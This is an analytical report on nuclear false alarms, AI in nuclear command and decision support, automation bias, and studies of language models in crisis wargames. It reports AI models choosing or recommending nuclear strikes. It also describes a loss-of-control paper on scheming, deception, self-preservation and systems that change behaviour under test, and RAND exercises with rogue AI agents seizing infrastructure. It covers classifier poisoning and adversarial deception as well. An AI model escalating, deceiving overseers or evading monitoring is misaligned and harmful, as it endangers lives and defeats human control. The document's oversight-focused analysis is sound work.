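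Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation passed into the live display in a way that nobody could exactly reproduce. NORAD spent four months on tests and analysis to find the cause (NORAD, 1980).

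Officers rejected the alarm after checking the sensor data directly. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, they reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the early-warning radars, and neither showed an attack. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that this took six minutes. Simulated attacks are meant to look plausible, so studying the screen more closely would probably not have exposed this one. The check worked because the attack existed only in NORAD's computers, downstream of the sensors.

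The alarm of 3 June 1980 looked much less convincing. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the sequence to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC's display showed two missiles, then 200, and in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false reading, the display showed 2,020 missiles. At twelve minutes the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already. NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, never showed anything wrong.

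Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers at every post soon decided that the data were wrong:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real launch would produce.
- The command posts were receiving different numbers from one another.

The chip was in a device that turned NORAD's results into messages. To prove that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Engineers quickly added a software safeguard, but it failed to prevent a repeat on 6 June. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages, which they previously could not see. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's data should be compared with the direct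 sensor data before the crews were alerted.

Some precautions continued after the threat had been ruled out. On 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the takeoff was part of the routine for a threat assessment conference. Such precautions can worry the other side. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

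The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to reject because the false signal came from the satellites themselves. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes how Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was at the Serpukhov-15 command centre near Moscow when his system reported five American intercontinental missiles. Soviet warning systems of the time gave 15 to 30 minutes' notice, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in Europe that could arrive in eight minutes.

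In interviews years later, Petrov said that he had not expected the United States to start a war with only five missiles and that he had distrusted the new satellite system. He reported a false alarm before ground radars could show whether missiles were coming. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov was right, but he assumed that a real attack would be massive. An officer who reasoned the same way in November 1979 would have had reason to believe the false alarm, because it showed a massive attack. He would also have dismissed a real attack that was small. Checking a warning against a different kind of sensor takes time, but it doesn't depend on guessing the enemy's plan.

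### How reassuring the record is

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the machines' output. Brown agreed that the human safeguards had worked. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor quoted by the National Security Archive, argues that officers might have gone further if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, and that officials preferred blaming a 46-cent chip to admitting faults in their organisation. GAO (1985), the auditing office of Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". By then the repairs had cost more than $16 million, and GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* adds that false events were still occurring.

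Sagan's point about timing seems the strongest of these, since all the alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when nobody had a particular reason to expect an attack that day. The officers' success in handling those alarms is weak evidence of how they would have behaved during a war in Europe.

Rejecting alarms also carries a risk. Brown wrote that he was determined to keep repeated false alarms from leading officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognised the bad data, and asked whether they could have handled a real attack that came right after it. An enemy who could cause harmless false alarms at will might use them to wear down the officers' attention before attacking. There is no sign that anybody has done this to a nuclear warning system.

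### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

In this example, which uses invented figures, a detector judges once an hour whether an attack is under way. It raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 hours without an attack and catches 99% of real attacks. The chance of an attack in any year is one in 1,000.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the detector raises 8,760 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0876 false alarms a year, or about one every 11 years. It raises 0.99 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00099 true alarms a year. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.0876), or about 1.1%. The chance is this low, even though the detector is right in 99.999% of quiet hours, because there are so many quiet hours and so few attacks.

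Now add a radar that confirms 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000.

| What the officers have | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| An alarm from the detector alone | 1.1% |
| The alarm, but the radar shows nothing | 0.01% |
| The alarm, and the radar confirms it | 92% |
| The same, but half of all false alarms also appear on the radar | 2.2% |
| The alarm alone, from a detector with a tenth as many false alarms | 10% |
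| The alarm alone, in a crisis with a one-in-ten yearly chance of attack | 53% |

A common-cause failure removes most of the radar's benefit. If half of the false alarms appear on both screens, confirmation raises the chance of a real attack only from 1.1% to 2.2%. Officers who thought the two sensors were independent would put that chance at 92%.

The first and last rows have the same detector and the same alarm. They differ only in how much reason the officers already had to expect an attack, which comes from intelligence and politics. So anyone who can make a government expect war can make it believe a false alarm without tampering with the warning system.

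### What machine learning changes

Computers have helped to interpret warning data for decades by following rules that programmers wrote. Participants in a workshop of 30 specialists counted such software as "classic AI", according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They understood that the United States uses it to combine data for early warning and is probably exploring machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI, and outsiders cannot settle the rest because much of the equipment is secret.

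A classifier, machine-learning software that sorts sensor readings into categories such as "missile" and "not a missile", needs many examples to learn from. The Federation's paper lists this as a drawback of such systems, along with their tendency to struggle when real conditions differ from those in training. No country has ever suffered a mass nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to rely on test launches and simulations. They could measure the classifier's false alarms quite well by testing it on thousands of harmless events, but they would have no way to measure how often it would recognise a real attack.

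Training on simulations would also make an accident like the one of November 1979 more dangerous. The false data came from software simulating a Soviet attack, and a classifier trained on similar software would quite possibly have rated it a very good match for an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes test data entering a live system again four months later, when equipment treated a simulated target in a radar test as real and NORAD convened a conference.

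An enemy can also try to deceive a classifier. The Federation's paper describes changes to an input that no human would notice but that make the software misclassify it. To deceive a warning satellite's classifier, an enemy would need to alter what the sensor picks up or break into the data link. A radar might still expose the deception, but if the same model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, one weakness could produce two matching errors, as in the fourth row of the table.

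Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds or changes training examples so that the finished system performs badly or makes particular kinds of errors. This normally requires access to the training data, but a country that launches missiles where its rivals can watch already supplies some of their data. It could in principle use similar flight patterns in all its tests and save a different one for war. This is conjecture, and other sensors might still detect the launch.

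Engineers can preserve the check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by letting officers see the sensor data without any AI interpretation. But they are under pressure not to, because there is too much data for people to read and the software is meant to spare them from reading it. Officers who saw only a combined picture with a confidence score would be in the position of SAC's duty officer in June 1980, but without the second display that gave him reason to doubt the first.

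### False confidence from outside the nuclear system

AI could influence a government's nuclear decisions even if the government kept it out of NC3 entirely. Shanahan, a retired American general, points out that leaders also rely on conventional sensors, intelligence reports and ordinary military networks, where AI is spreading with much less scrutiny. His examples include the image-recognition models in the American military AI programme Project Maven and the large language models that staff use to analyse a mission.

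Suppose an image classifier mistakes a convoy of ordinary lorries for mobile missile launchers. An analyst asks a language model to summarise the week's reports, and the summary includes a claim that the enemy is dispersing its missiles. A second analyst reads the summary and raises her estimate of the risk of war. By the time an ambiguous alarm arrives from a satellite, the officers at the warning centre have moved from the first row of the table to the last. The two analysts appear to be independent sources, and nobody at the centre knows that both relied on the same classifier.

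Shanahan considers that ignorance a danger in itself. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text, images or video, in assessments that support nuclear options. Automation bias, which worsens in a crisis, would make such errors harder to catch. Saltini and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call entanglement. Many American NC3 systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions, so it is hard to say where the nuclear system ends or to confine AI to one type of mission.

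Fabricated material could deliberately produce the same effect. Shanahan mentions fake audio or video of political or military leaders, and disinformation written by language models to manipulate warning indicators, public opinion or even a military's internal messages. A fake video of a president announcing mobilisation might influence how seriously someone takes a radar warning, even though it would not affect the radar itself. The deception would not need to last long. The officers in 1979 needed about six minutes to reject a false attack warning with raw sensor data to consult, and no equivalent data exists for a foreign leader's intentions.

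AI might also prevent false alarms. Saltini and colleagues expect it to help combine data from several sensors, which would reduce false positives and confirm threats faster, for instance by telling warheads from decoys. Shanahan accepts that better warning and situational awareness could be stabilising in some contexts. In the invented example, cutting false alarms to a tenth of their original number raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1.1% to 10%, a large gain for officers who have minutes to decide.

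This reply is most persuasive for errors with natural causes. Hart and Goldwater describe a continuing struggle to make the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming officers with detections of other infrared sources. Software could learn a good deal from thousands of these past detections, but a classifier that dismissed more of them might also dismiss a real attack, so the always/never problem would remain. The War on the Rocks article predicts only incremental gains in speed and quality, since the American warning system is already advanced.

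Simulated data and a faulty chip caused two of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, so natural errors were only part of the problem. Better interpretation of satellite data would not have prevented either conference. The fixes were ordinary changes to testing and message formats. The Federation's workshop recommended comparing any proposed use of AI with simpler upgrades or changes of doctrine that might achieve the same result with less risk. Its participants knew of no American guidance for making that comparison.

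### Warning of an AI emergency

Nobody has built satellites or radars to detect a rogue AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs that would precede a threat and then watch for them. It lists seven signs for AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals its designers did not intend, and gradual drift in behaviour. The paper uses "loss of control" more loosely, to mean that a system has exceeded its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results.

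The paper's warning scale starts at level 0, when nobody has observed any of the seven signs. At level 1 the signs appear only in research or controlled tests, at level 2 in isolated incidents in real use, and at level 3 in consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 means widespread incidents with measurable harm, several signs together in one case and evidence of deliberate concealment. At level 5 the means of control have failed and corrective measures do not work. The paper gives experimental or real-world examples of all seven signs, including systems that altered their behaviour when they detected a test.

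That last finding makes the scale harder to interpret, because an AI system that is good at deception may give fewer warning signs than one that is bad at it. Missile warning doesn't have this problem, since a missile gives off heat whatever its operators intend. A low reading on the scale could mean that AI systems are safe or that the most capable ones are avoiding detection. There is also no obvious second source to check the reading against, because most of the evidence comes from the companies that build and run the systems. Independent records of network traffic or electricity use might provide one, if a rogue AI could not alter those as well.

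### Finding out who did it

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an attack. After a cyberattack, investigators might start with the computers that sent the malicious traffic. They then have to find out who controlled those computers, since attackers often use other people's, and whether that person was working for a government. If an AI agent carried out the attack, investigators also need to know which model it ran on, who launched it, and whether it was still following anyone's instructions. A rogue agent could leave much the same traces as one working for a spy agency, especially if the rogue agent originally worked for that agency.

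RAND tested how much this matters in its Robot Insurgency exercises, the four simulations of a National Security Council committee described earlier. Smith and colleagues ran them over two months starting in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played cabinet-level officials who had to recommend a course of action to the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

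The four runs had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players, or 50 in all. Seven were current or former senior officials of the kind who sit on such a committee, 10 were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run had government experience, but only one person in the third did.

In the first turn, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems in the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss who might have done it and recommend a response.

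In the second turn, set a week later, the players receive confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players reconsider their earlier advice and recommend new actions.

### Why the responses excluded one another

In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. The last column of the table is an inference from their reasoning, not a RAND finding.

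| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | The United States confronts a country whose help it may need |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, if possible with China in it | The coalition hunts for people while the AI spreads, or includes the attacker |
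| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread | If China did it, the attacker learns about American defences and gains time |

The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. Doing some of each might well be worse than doing either alone. If the United States moved warships towards Taiwan as a precaution and also asked Beijing to open its networks to a joint investigation, Chinese leaders would have good reason to think the request was part of an attack.

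This gives an attacker an incentive to lie about its identity. A hostile state could disguise its operation as a rogue AI to gain time and cooperation, and a rogue AI could plant evidence against a state to make its opponents fight each other. RAND's account includes neither possibility, but a government aware of both would have trouble trusting even clear evidence of who was responsible.

Some players in every run wanted the government to invest in rapid attribution of AI-enabled attacks. They needed to know where an AI agent came from, who owned it, and whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. They thought this would be difficult, partly because much of the expertise is in AI companies and the government has limited authority to monitor an AI's behaviour on private networks, so it would depend on what the networks' owners told it. Fear of further attacks pushed players towards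 more aggressive and disruptive measures, and a government that took too long to attribute an attack would have to make decisions under that same fear.

### Actions worth taking in every case

The players also looked for "no-regret" actions, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to harden cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets such as command, control and communications. They would also isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles. Hardening command communications is perhaps the clearest example of a no-regret action, because both moving against China and appealing to it would depend on those communications.

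Even these actions needed information the players did not have. In all four runs they doubted whether the United States could shut down such machines widely. They did not know which systems were most exposed or how to take them offline safely, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Any shutdown would also need cooperation from the companies, some of them abroad, that build and run the machines. Some players suggested physical switches inside the machines, since a compromised machine might ignore an instruction sent over the network.

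In the second turn, players in every run wanted to attack the rogue AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care, and a channel to Beijing set up in advance. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

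All four groups recommended responses that would require large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary ways of contacting them unreliable. The experienced people in the other three groups appear to have assumed, without remarking on it, that humans would still be able to exercise command. Everyone they needed to talk to was in the room, so they had little reason to question that assumption.

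### What the exercises cannot show

The exercises tested what people would recommend if they could trust what they were told. An expert briefed the players in each turn and answered their questions. No briefings were forged, and no sensors gave false readings. In the first turn it was difficult to tell who was responsible for the attack, but in the second the players were told the answer as fact. After a week, real officials might still disagree about who was responsible, or might have blamed the wrong party.

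The players were also human principals making recommendations to a president. They did not have to send an order, prove it was genuine or find out whether anyone had obeyed it. The game had no opponent who reacted to their choices, so it cannot show whether a shutdown or counterattack would have worked.

Four runs of one scenario don't measure how likely such an attack is, and they are too few to establish what governments in general would do. RAND picked many of the players for their work on AI or their interest in it, and changed the scenario slightly between runs. Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view, and say that players in later runs may be able to attribute the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. A harder test of human command would be to make one of the briefings false and not tell the players which.

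## Human decisions made with AI advice

A leader who has a credible warning and a suspect must still choose a response. The players in RAND's exercises reached their recommendations by arguing with one another. In a real headquarters, decision-support systems now do part of that work. This software gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes actions, for a human who decides. A commander who relies on such a system can keep the right to decide yet contribute little judgement to the decision.

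### From selection to approval

Suppose a general is holding a river line. Overnight, drones and satellites detect 4,000 objects on the far bank. Her software discards most of them as civilian or unimportant and displays 60. It then ranks three plans, with an attack on a fuel convoy first and a confidence score of 87% for that plan. It also predicts that the convoy will reach a forest in six minutes, after which the attack will no longer be possible. The general reads the summary and approves the plan.

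By the time the commander decides, the software has already made several choices. She cannot ask about the 3,940 objects she never saw. The three plans are all attacks, so she would have to think of any other option herself, such as waiting or telephoning the enemy commander. She has six minutes, which is too short to send a scout. She can approve with one press of a button, but to refuse she would have to explain to her staff why she knows better than a system that is usually right.

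Each step is reasonable, since nobody can read 4,000 reports in a night. But if the convoy is carrying refugees and the software mislabelled it at the start, nothing later in the process is likely to reveal the mistake, because every screen she might check shows the same label.

### Systems in use

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the American plan for connecting military sensors, headquarters and weapons. "Combined" means that allies take part. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the plan's three pillars as "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly to "make sense", where it organises and analyses incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The strategy also aims to integrate the nuclear command system, NC3, so software built to advise commanders in conventional war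 could end up close to nuclear decisions. Progress is hard to judge from outside. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide its CJADC2 investments and measure what they achieve.

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help staff identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that 20 people at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. The paper also cites reporting that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, where information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes. American forces struck thousands of targets in a short time.

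Working with a smaller staff is an achievement, but it leaves fewer people who might notice an error. For example, an analyst who spends an hour on one building may remember that it used to be a school.

Other armies have similar tools. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool battlefield reports and recommend actions, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to check each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders exercised judgement once, when they set that level, rather than for each person Lavender suggested.

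Most military decision-support systems were still in research and development in May 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues. Large language models are a newer addition, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes them as entering defence and national-security work. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-First" approach and treats adoption as a race, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) notes. Much less is public about the use of AI in nuclear command. Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside government knew how any given country used AI for any specific nuclear-command task.

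### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (omission). *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment in a national-security setting, measured how willing people were to change their minds on a machine's advice. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

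Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training. They varied at random whether the advice was right. For comparison, participants got no advice in some rounds.

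People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as the overconfidence of people who know a little about a subject. But switching is only a rough sign of bias, because changing a wrong answer to a right one is sensible.

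Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers only AI advice given in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Result | Civilians | Cadets |
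|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Trials in which people rejected right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all the trials in the comparison, including those with the other kind of advice. The last row counts only wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and accuracy in practice, so it better shows what happens when the machine makes a mistake. Cadets changed their answers more often when their adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was not (4.6%), while the description made little difference to civilians.

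Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' encouraging results. The experiment cannot establish that, since people who choose West Point may differ from other students in many ways. The civilians also did barely better than chance during practice, with 52% correct against the cadets' 77%, so they had good reason to take advice even if it was sometimes wrong.

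The set-up also probably makes people look more independent than they would be in a headquarters, because every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. The general at the river saw the recommendation first and had no earlier opinion to defend. The main comparison left out the harder rounds because participants could not verify the advice in them, although commanders often cannot verify advice either. It also could not measure omission.

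A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

### Air-defence crews

In 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft in two separate incidents, killing three people. Failures in its automated tracking, and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, contributed to the shootdowns. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The established practice of defaulting towards the automated settings helped turn that error into an attack.

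Established practice also played a role in the shootdowns, so it is hard to blame them on automation bias alone. A crew that follows its training and accepts the automatic classification may be doing what its superiors want. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly about newer systems that if written procedures call for soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who approved the procedures.

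Rejecting correct advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly as accepting wrong advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that and relied on their own wrong judgement. In the aircraft experiment, algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, although the measure of aversion also counts people who were sure of their first answer.

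Telling crews to trust their machines less would therefore have been good advice for the Patriot units but bad advice for the crew of the Vincennes. Both needed a quick way to check whether the machine's output was correct.

### Language models as national leaders

An air-defence system classifies objects, whereas a language model can recommend a whole course of action. Researchers have placed such models in simulated crises to see what they tend to recommend or do.

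In earlier experiments from 2024, described by Fujimoto and Benz, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign-policy decisions for invented nations. Another model generated the consequences. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start, sometimes suddenly and with little warning. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models produced rare cases of extreme violence or nuclear use.

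Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis scenario with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play longer games. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. The 21 games had 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself.

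In each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The possible actions ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a full nuclear exchange. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and informed only the side whose action had changed.

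In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

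The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and simulated accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser escalations into all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear-level actions. The models never used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities and sometimes included a statement that an opportunity might not come again, which a model could reasonably take as encouragement to act.

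### Models as advisers

Payne's 95% figure comes from models playing heads of state, whose moves take effect at once, so it does not estimate how often a government with an AI adviser would use nuclear weapons. A leader can ignore an adviser's recommendation, ask for another or notice that it is absurd. The leader may also ask the adviser for the arguments against going to war, whereas a model playing a leader has a character to portray and a game to win. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

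An AI model can do harm less visibly when it helps write routine reports that shape a leader's expectations and the leader does not know it was involved.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested AI models as advisers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about whether to escalate a crisis. Eight models had to recommend one option from a fixed set. They answered each version of each question five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers.

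In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's, so they do not show that advisers are far more restrained than players. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. If a model had a 10% chance of choosing a nuclear option each turn, independently of earlier turns, it would choose one at least once in about 81% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A real crisis also involves many decisions.

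Inconsistency in the answers may matter more to a commander than the average answer. Five runs of the same escalation question all gave the same answer only 43% of the time. A staff officer who asks once gets an answer that could easily have been different, and one who wants support for a plan she already favours can keep asking until she gets it. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the country they were advising was North Korea. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, which their study design cannot test. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when sentences were added about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

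*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how strongly a prompt can influence an AI adviser. Nine models advised Alpha, a fictional nuclear-armed country competing with a country that had no nuclear weapons. The history of the crisis was fixed, and each model chose only the last move, on a scale from doing nothing to a nuclear launch. In the prompt, Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win and that there could be no retaliation, and did not mention civilians or morality. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, even when Alpha was about to win anyway. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

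The figures below show how often five of the models launched when the prompt was in English, with 30 runs for each situation.

| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

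Translating the prompt into Japanese cut Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to zero when Alpha was winning easily. Models that launched almost every time in English did so in Japanese too. Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, telling it to reason in English raised its launch rate in that situation from 40% to 93%, while the rate was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. A staff officer might add such an instruction just to be able to read the model's reasoning.

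All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It used no tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games without deadlines, and it recommended nuclear options in at most 23% of its escalation answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, but it nearly always launched in Touchent's game. The wording, goals and rules of each test evidently mattered a great deal, so a commander can learn little from a label like "cautious" or "aggressive" about how a model will respond to her own staff's questions.

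These results do not show how a model would affect a real leader, because no leader took part. The percentages will also become outdated quickly as companies replace their models. The models' sensitivity to how a scenario is presented may last longer, since it appeared in 2024 and again in 2026 with much newer models.

### Persuasion

A model's recommendation matters only if someone accepts it, and language models are good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and winners of an online persuasion tournament.

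The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the humans, even when the humans chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn a £1,000 bonus. In the last experiment, AI was about three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

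The experts in these experiments did the persuading, so the results don't show that AI can readily persuade experts, let alone officials in a crisis. A defence minister considering a military strike knows the subject, has colleagues to consult and must answer for the consequences, but she may also be tired, frightened and short of time. Nobody has tested which of these influences would be stronger.

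An AI system that can answer every objection within seconds, with a dozen facts that nobody in the room has time to check, would have an advantage over a minister's human advisers. Limiting the system to one page of advice, delivered at the same time as the human advice, might remove much of that advantage. It would also be a sensible precaution against a compromised or rogue system trying to lead officials towards a particular decision.

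### What a human in the loop needs

Governments often answer worries about military AI by promising to keep a human "in the loop". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some version of this promise about nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues. Keeping a human in the loop protects against a wrong recommendation only if that person has time to examine it, information from a source other than the AI system, and a real option to reject it.

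A commander can stop a wrong recommendation only if all three needs are met, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose she has time to examine 90% of the recommendations she receives. When she examines a wrong one, her information reveals the error 90% of the time, and when she objects, her refusal takes effect 90% of the time. She then stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the wrong recommendations. The figures here and in the other rows are invented.

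| Has time | Information reveals the error | Refusal takes effect | Wrong recommendations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 41% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

A human approves every action in all five rows, so all five would satisfy a promise to keep one in the loop.

Time is the easiest of the three to measure. A commander who approves 300 targets in a ten-hour shift has an average of two minutes for each, minus any time lost to meals and interruptions. That might be enough to confirm the position of a tank in an open field, but probably not to find out who is inside a house. An army that buys software to strike faster will be tempted to use the time saved to carry out more strikes.

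Independent information is harder to provide. Lin points out that people can recognise a machine-learning system's bad outputs only if they can check them against the truth. He adds that such systems work by statistical association and cannot by themselves give the causes behind a conclusion. Asking the model to justify its recommendation may therefore produce a fluent explanation that adds no evidence. A photograph, a call to a patrol or a report from an analyst who has not seen the recommendation would be more useful. The officers who rejected the false missile warning of November 1979 had independent information because they could look at the raw sensor data.

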